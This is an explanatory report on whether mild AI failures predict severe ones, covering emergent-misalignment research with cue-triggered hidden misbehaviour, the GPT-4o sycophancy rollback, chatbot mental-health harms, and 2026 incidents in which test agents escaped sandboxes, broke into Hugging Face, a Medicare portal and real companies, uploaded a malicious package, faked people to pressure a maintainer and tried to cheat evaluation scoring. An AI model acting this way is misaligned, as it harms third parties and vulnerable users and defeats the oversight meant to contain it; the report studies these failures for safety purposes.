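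A sudden increase in insecure code could therefore be a symptom of a broader problem. But the researchers created the narrow fault by training on deliberately bad answers. Their results don't show that a model is more likely to recommend a bank robbery if it writes insecure code for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of skill.

### A warning sign inside the model

The OpenAI researchers then looked for the shared cause using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out the ten features, of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" because it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them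 misbehave less.

This feature also became more active before the model's answers showed a problem. The researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, then asked them 44 test questions. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% for misbehaviour on the test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

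This sign is the closest known equivalent of Hy's law for AI models. It is easy to measure, appears early and helps cause the misbehaviour. Among the models the researchers examined, it separated the misaligned from the aligned without error. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models, and amplifying a single feature caused up to 62% of answers to be misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training partly predicts how well aligned its answer will be afterwards.

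No one has yet measured the ratio that Hy's law would require, such as how many serious harms to expect for a given rise in the feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was an easy one. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common enough for a grader to find, and they could compare each model with a copy saved just before a short period of training.

### When training hides the symptom

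The OpenAI researchers found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They trained a model on insecure code, then on only 120 examples of secure code, and the share of its answers that were misaligned fell to 0.1%.

Dubiński and colleagues show that such a result can be misleading. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, and asked the models eight questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment. They then repeated the questions with an added instruction to format the answer as Python code, a cue that resembled the insecure code in the training data.

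| Model | Misaligned answers, no cue (up to 90% insecure code) | With the cue, 20% insecure code | With the cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not fully solve the problem either. Models could then pass the usual test and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. The cue can also be an ordinary subject. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

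In these models, training almost eliminated the mild failures that the usual test could detect but left the underlying tendency, much like a drug that lowers bilirubin without protecting the liver. Real training data usually mixes a few bad examples with many good ones, so this could happen by accident. The training also made the models misbehave less often when the cue was present, but a developer could not estimate the remaining risk from the low failure rate on the usual test.

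### Whether failures become less consistent

If a model consistently pursues a bad aim, one might expect that aim to affect small decisions as well as large ones. If its failures are mostly random slips, there may be no lasting trait for a mild failure to reveal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which is more common by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

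error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as its mistakes become more scattered.

In the programming tasks, automatic checks gave each program a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure. If the model passes one such check in a share q of its attempts, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). For that check, therefore,

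error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / (1 − q) = q

A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, because failing is the exception.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also produced less consistent errors than shorter ones, even though both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

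If they are right, many severe failures will have no consistent motive that a cheap test could detect in advance. The rate of failure could still be predictable, just as a country's crash rate changes little from year to year even though nobody knows which drivers will crash. Inconsistent failures may even be easier to find by asking a model the same question many times.

The measure is also a poor guide to whether a rare failure is deliberate. By the formula above, a model that fails 1 in 1,000 attempts at the same task has an error-incoherence of 0.999, whether the failure is an accident or sabotage.

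### What critics say about the "hot mess" paper

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the everyday one and that the experiments do not support conclusions about future alignment. Replying in the comments, the "Hot Mess" researchers conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and they revised the accompanying blog post. They defended the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors as extremely robust, and argued that a deceptive model would appear in their measure as consistent error. This is true if the model deceives on every attempt, but not if it waits for a rare opportunity.

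*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, so the scatter may come from the questions and not from the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. If so, a developer who saw it rise wouldn't know which mild failures to watch.

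Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the paper's measurements but disputes what they imply for policy. She reads the paper as suggesting that organisations should concentrate on preventing accidents instead of constraining misaligned goals. She argues that it cannot support this advice because its method needs tasks with known correct answers, which real decisions often lack. She also worries about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass every check while slowly becoming less true.

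Her objection to the method is persuasive, but she has less evidence that drift is common. Her main example is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Those recalls suggest weak testing before sale, not necessarily gradual change afterwards. Her summary also makes the paper sound more dismissive of bad goals than it is. The paper calls for more research on models that learn the wrong goal because their developers rewarded the wrong thing.

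### Comparing mild and severe failures across models

A more direct approach would be to measure mild and severe failures in many models and check whether models with more mild failures also have more severe ones. No published study appears to have done this for serious harm in real-world use, though two studies from 2026 come closest.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 sets of bad or misleading examples, which gave them 104 altered models. They compared the usual eight-question test with a much larger one of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, they calculated

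change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time.

The score on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change, so it was a good guide to how much a model had deteriorated overall. It was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had deteriorated, explaining 79% of the variation in hostility towards humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Models trained on wrong mathematical answers scored 0 on the eight questions on average, although their deception had increased by 0.31. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons changed least, by at most 0.18 in any model's average. A model can therefore become much worse overall without becoming equally worse in the behaviour its developer fears most.

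A good starting score is also weak evidence that a model will stay aligned after further training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. This may partly be because their scores had more room to drop, and the paper acknowledges that some models may be more sensitive to any further training.

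The other study tests a forecast. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, an independent researcher unconnected with the OpenAI team, asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and had other models grade each error from 0.5 for a slight imprecision to 4 for a confident fabrication. He borrowed a formula that seismologists use to relate small earthquakes to large ones:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. Wang estimated b from errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more each model would make on the hardest questions.

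The predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.44, far below the 0.75 Wang had set in advance as the standard for success. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. Mild errors thus gave some indication of which models would make severe errors more often, but not of how many they would make. Wang's explanation is that hard questions make errors of every severity more common, and this increase cannot show up in results from easy questions.

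Wang also had people classify 519 graded answers by cause. Failures to recall a fact accounted for 71% of the mildest errors and 14% of the most severe, while fabrication rose from 0% to 39%. This resembles the factory in which slips cause most of the minor injuries and gas leaks cause most of the major ones. But Wang's result is partly circular, because the grading scale defines its highest scores as fabrication. The grading models also often gave the same answer different severity scores, and even the worst error in the study was only a false statement.

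### A study that would settle the question

In a better study, researchers would choose their measures of mild failures before each model's release, such as scores on routine tests, the activity of internal features and the rate of near misses. They would then measure severe failures separately, using importance sampling, attempts by experts to elicit them, and the number of confirmed harms after release divided by exposure.

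They would need many models. The number required for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A correlation of 0.5 takes 29 models and one of 0.3 takes 85. Successive versions from one company resemble each other and count for less, so several companies would probably have to share data.

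To test whether the ratio is stable, the researchers could estimate it from some companies' models and use it to predict severe failures in other companies' models. They should also check that the mild measures predict severe failures better than general ability does. The most informative test would compare versions of a model from before and after its developer trained away a mild failure. If severe failures fell by a similar proportion, the two kinds of failure would probably share a cause, but if severe failures stayed the same, the training would have improved the evaluation score without making them rarer.

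Even this study could include only harms that happen often enough for researchers to count them. A harm that follows 1 in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations, which is enough to compare models if most cases are discovered. For a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers would have to assume that the ratio they found for lesser harms still applies.

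## How harms to chatbot users came to light

No company has published a study like this, but several serious harms to chatbot users have become public, most of them involving ChatGPT. OpenAI has described many of its release tests, so we can check what those tests showed before anyone noticed the harms.

### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave a short account in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a fuller one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

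OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked like an improvement, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

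The update went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who chat with each new model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

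The company had to weigh good figures against a few people's unease, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users complained about ChatGPT's flattery. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT gave. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

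This failure wasn't rare, and a single message could bring it out. If even 5% of answers had been noticeably sycophantic, 59 ordinary prompts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one. A cheap routine test could therefore have caught the problem, but OpenAI had not included sycophancy in its release tests. The A/B test could not make up for this because it judged the model by users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well.

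OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when an A/B test looks good, and to let volunteers try some new models first. Neither account says whether the update injured anyone. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days because so many people encountered it, but harms that affect fewer people have taken much longer to surface.

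### Deaths that families took to court

OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its routine safety measures for suicide and self-harm are longstanding, but the public learned of possible failures from bereaved families.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide, and his parents, Matt and Maria, took OpenAI to court in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that they presented logs of his conversations with ChatGPT and allege that it encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and argues that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. In November 2025, the New York Times reported four wrongful-death suits against the company.

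Months can pass between a user's conversations with a chatbot and a lawsuit. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025, and her mother sued in June 2026. Her mother alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months and that OpenAI never alerted anyone (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, 2026). Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents allege in their lawsuit that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody warned them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

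Journalists drew attention to delusions among chatbot users. Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times about people whose mental health deteriorated after they asked a chatbot questions, and her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. Lawyers have since alleged that ChatGPT worsened the mental health crisis of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025.

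By June 2026, a California court was handling at least 18 related suits together, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October. The claims in these suits are allegations, and in most such cases nobody has established that chatbot use caused the injury. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a complaint does give only one side's account.

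Counting deaths among users would not show whether ChatGPT causes suicides either. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people dies by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year, and some of those people would have confided in ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 800 more deaths, but nobody could tell from the individual cases which deaths those were.

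Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's standard release tests did not cover delusions or emotional dependence, so even if the allegation is true, more time would have helped with these harms only if OpenAI had used it for new kinds of test.

### The tests OpenAI added

OpenAI included both subjects in its standard safety tests from October 2025. It was already researching emotional dependence in April, so it knew the harm was possible, but it had not turned that research into a release test.

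OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The table shows the share of answers that an automated grader found acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Subject | In the standard release tests before? | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | No | 27% | 92% |
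| Emotional dependence | No | 50% | 97% |

The August model did far better on suicide, the one subject OpenAI was already testing, than on the other two subjects. This suggests that routine tests lead developers to fix the problems those tests measure, though the three sets of conversations may also differ in difficulty.

On the test of psychosis, mania and delusions, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimates that failures in real conversations on these subjects fell by 65%. The test may exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers. If it chose some of them because the August model had failed on them, almost any new model would look better. Part of the improvement in real use may also come from sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI said in September that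 it was beginning to do this, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### How many people are affected

Alongside the new tests, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of these problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the estimates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

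| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including less explicit suicidal thoughts) |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI does not appear to have updated these shares. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares were unchanged, at least 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.35 million would fall into each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warns that its detectors flag some harmless conversations and that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

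The table counts people who seem to be in difficulty, but does not show whether ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often it answered them badly. OpenAI reports that bad answers about suicide became 65% less frequent but does not give the rate before or after. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, and each of the 1.2 million people received one answer that mattered, 42,000 people a week would get a bad one. If it fell from 0.1% to 0.035%, the number would be 420.

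The test scores cannot fill this gap. The October model failed on 9% of the test conversations about suicide, but OpenAI selected those conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying that rate by 1.2 million would be a mistake.

A random sample would avoid this bias but contain too few relevant cases. Only about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of including none. For harms this rare, a small test can't both concentrate on difficult cases and represent ordinary use.

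### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of harm, which they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it gives them false beliefs, leads them to moral judgements that are not really their own, or gets them to act against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone.

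The study covered about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, another step grouped similar conversations and summarised them.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

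The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The two groups may overlap. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

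The ratings are less reliable than the narrow margins of error around these figures suggest. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates. They also studied only Claude and could not follow a person from one conversation to the next.

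To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 older conversations to which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. That increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of user who rates conversations may have changed.

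Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgements, and often regretted it. This is strong evidence against using satisfaction ratings to detect delusions, and it helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test gave no warning in April 2025.

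### Why single prompts miss these harms

Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations partly because harm can develop step by step. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in one group of severe cases, where users began by suspecting that somebody was watching them and Claude confirmed the suspicion over 30 to 50 or more exchanges while the supposed conspiracy grew. Most conversations that could distort a user's view of reality escalated in this way. A test with one message would include only the first suspicion, which a model might handle well.

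The same answer can also help one person and hurt another. Advice to stop speaking to a relative may protect someone from abuse but isolate someone who has paranoid delusions. Hindustan Times mentions a lawsuit in which parents allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT advised her to reduce her epilepsy medication. The danger of such advice depends on the patient's condition, which a grader may not know.

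Average scores hide these differences between users. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all traffic. A model could become much worse for lonely people without much change in its average score.

The harm usually happens after the conversation. A user may leave a partner, stop taking medicine or die, but the developer sees only that they have stopped sending messages, as many users do for ordinary reasons. The families who sued could connect a death with a conversation because they knew about both.

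### What simulated conversations measure

OpenAI began to address the first of these problems in October 2025 with a set of long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. But a fixed conversation already contains an earlier model's replies, so a new model starts in a situation it might have avoided or made worse.

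OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic method for tests of mental health, emotional dependence and self-harm. As in Anthropic's tests, a simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies. OpenAI has this user try to draw out a bad reply. A grader checks every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests check only the last. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

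A high score on this measure can still leave many conversations with a failure. If 99% of replies comply and failures are independent, the chance that a conversation with 100 replies contains at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations. Fewer people would then receive a bad reply, but those who did would receive several, which could be worse for someone with a growing delusion. A developer should also report the share of conversations with at least one failure and the number of failures in each of those conversations.

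GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored about as well as its predecessor in these simulations. OpenAI also tried the model with real users before full release and saw no increase in undesirable answers about mental health, dependence or self-harm, but said it would investigate "disparities" between its tests and results from real use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* repeated the simulations and added the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18, the year after the Raines sued over their son's death.

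These tests measure whether a model follows OpenAI's policies. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz objects that he cares more about whether a response helps or harms the user. The criticism is fair, because a model could follow every rule and still leave a desperate person feeling dismissed. Clinicians' ratings come closer to measuring help or harm, but they too assess the text of an answer rather than its effect on the user.

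No multi-turn mental-health test appears to have been checked against what later happened to users, so we don't know how well these tests predict harm. A developer could start to find out during an A/B test by asking volunteers in both groups about their wellbeing some weeks later. Suppose 2% of vulnerable volunteers have a mental health emergency within a month, and a model with a better test score lowers this to 1.8%. The developer would need about 73,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a company with 900 million weekly users, if enough of them agree to take part. Detecting a similar 10% reduction in deaths, from a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, would require following about 15 million people in each group for a year.

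## How unauthorised actions by AI agents came to light

An agent's actions leave more evidence than a chatbot does when it harms a user. The developer usually keeps a record of the commands the agent ran, and the owner of a computer it enters may notice the intrusion. Yet several of the unauthorised actions that became public in 2026 had gone unnoticed for two months or more. They all happened while companies or governments were training or testing models, not in ordinary use.

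### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intruder earlier that week. Its security software, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise, had picked up several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It concluded that the attacker was also a system of AI agents, but did not know whose.

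OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got online and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

METR and Redwood Research staff investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers so that they could cheat. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

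OpenAI did not suspect its own agents at first. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

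OpenAI had received earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI shut the server down, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

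Four days after testing resumed, the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its monitoring had therefore detected relevant near misses, but nobody connected them in time.

The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, which was outside their remit, so their findings can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why it missed the warnings. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their account of the attack is probably right in outline.

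### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing. In mid-August it found that on 18 June an agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the agent was researching medical spending and found a way around the portal's blocks. The portal contains national statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

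The Australian government's systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before notifying the government and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

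Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay in notifying his government, but about two thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A legal duty to report incidents quickly could have shortened only the rest.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude had got online. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

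In each case Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

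The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's security software had removed the malicious package in under an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only through its own review.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) explains that it found the incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set of test runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked.

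Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The search could still have missed an incident if the first scan did not select the transcript or Claude misjudged it.

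### Why the average rate misleads

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is an average of about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain no incident is

(1 − 3/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 98%

One of the incidents consisted of four runs, so six runs involved a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. Counting runs instead of incidents slightly lowers the chance that a routine evaluation of this size would have found no break-ins, to 96%.

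BTW Media points out that the figure of 141,006 runs measures how far Anthropic searched, not how often Claude fails in general. Claude broke into a real system in about 4 of every 100,000 of those runs, but that rate can't be applied to all tests. The later search covered 481 million transcripts, including seven runs with break-ins, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had mostly added transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because Claude had become thousands of times safer.

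All the break-ins happened in environments from one supplier that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs in these environments, so suppose there were 200. The failure rate would then be 6 in 200, or 3%, and 100 runs under those conditions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one break-in. A random sample of 1,000 runs from the whole collection would include only one or two from the faulty environments.

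A developer who knew about the fault could therefore have found the behaviour with a small test. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the fault, and a developer who did would presumably have fixed it first.

OpenAI's agents also misbehaved mostly under particular conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise the company's infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

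### Ten of 122 runs

UK AISI found a much higher rate in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The institute had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. When they reviewed the transcripts, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

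Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's average. At that rate, 35 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. Part of the gap arises because UK AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

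The rate of unsanctioned actions differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. An average across models can therefore obscure as much variation as an average across environments.

UK AISI published its findings on 4 August. A second testing organisation reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

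### How the cases compare

The table gives the time from the start of each incident to its discovery by the affected organisation or by whoever was running the agents. Dates are in 2026.

| Case | When it happened | Who detected it | Delay | Made public | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About 7 months | September | No test covered the situation |
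| Three other Claude models | From April | Anthropic, in a search of old runs | About 3 months for the earliest | 30 July | Milder misconduct in release tests |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a search of old runs | About 2 months | 24 September | Agents had bypassed internet limits in May |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Up to 5 days; 9 days for OpenAI | 16 July; 21 July by OpenAI | Internal reports and alerts from May to July |
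| UK AISI's tests | 25–28 July | UK AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | 4 August | No test, but OpenAI had disclosed its case on 21 July |

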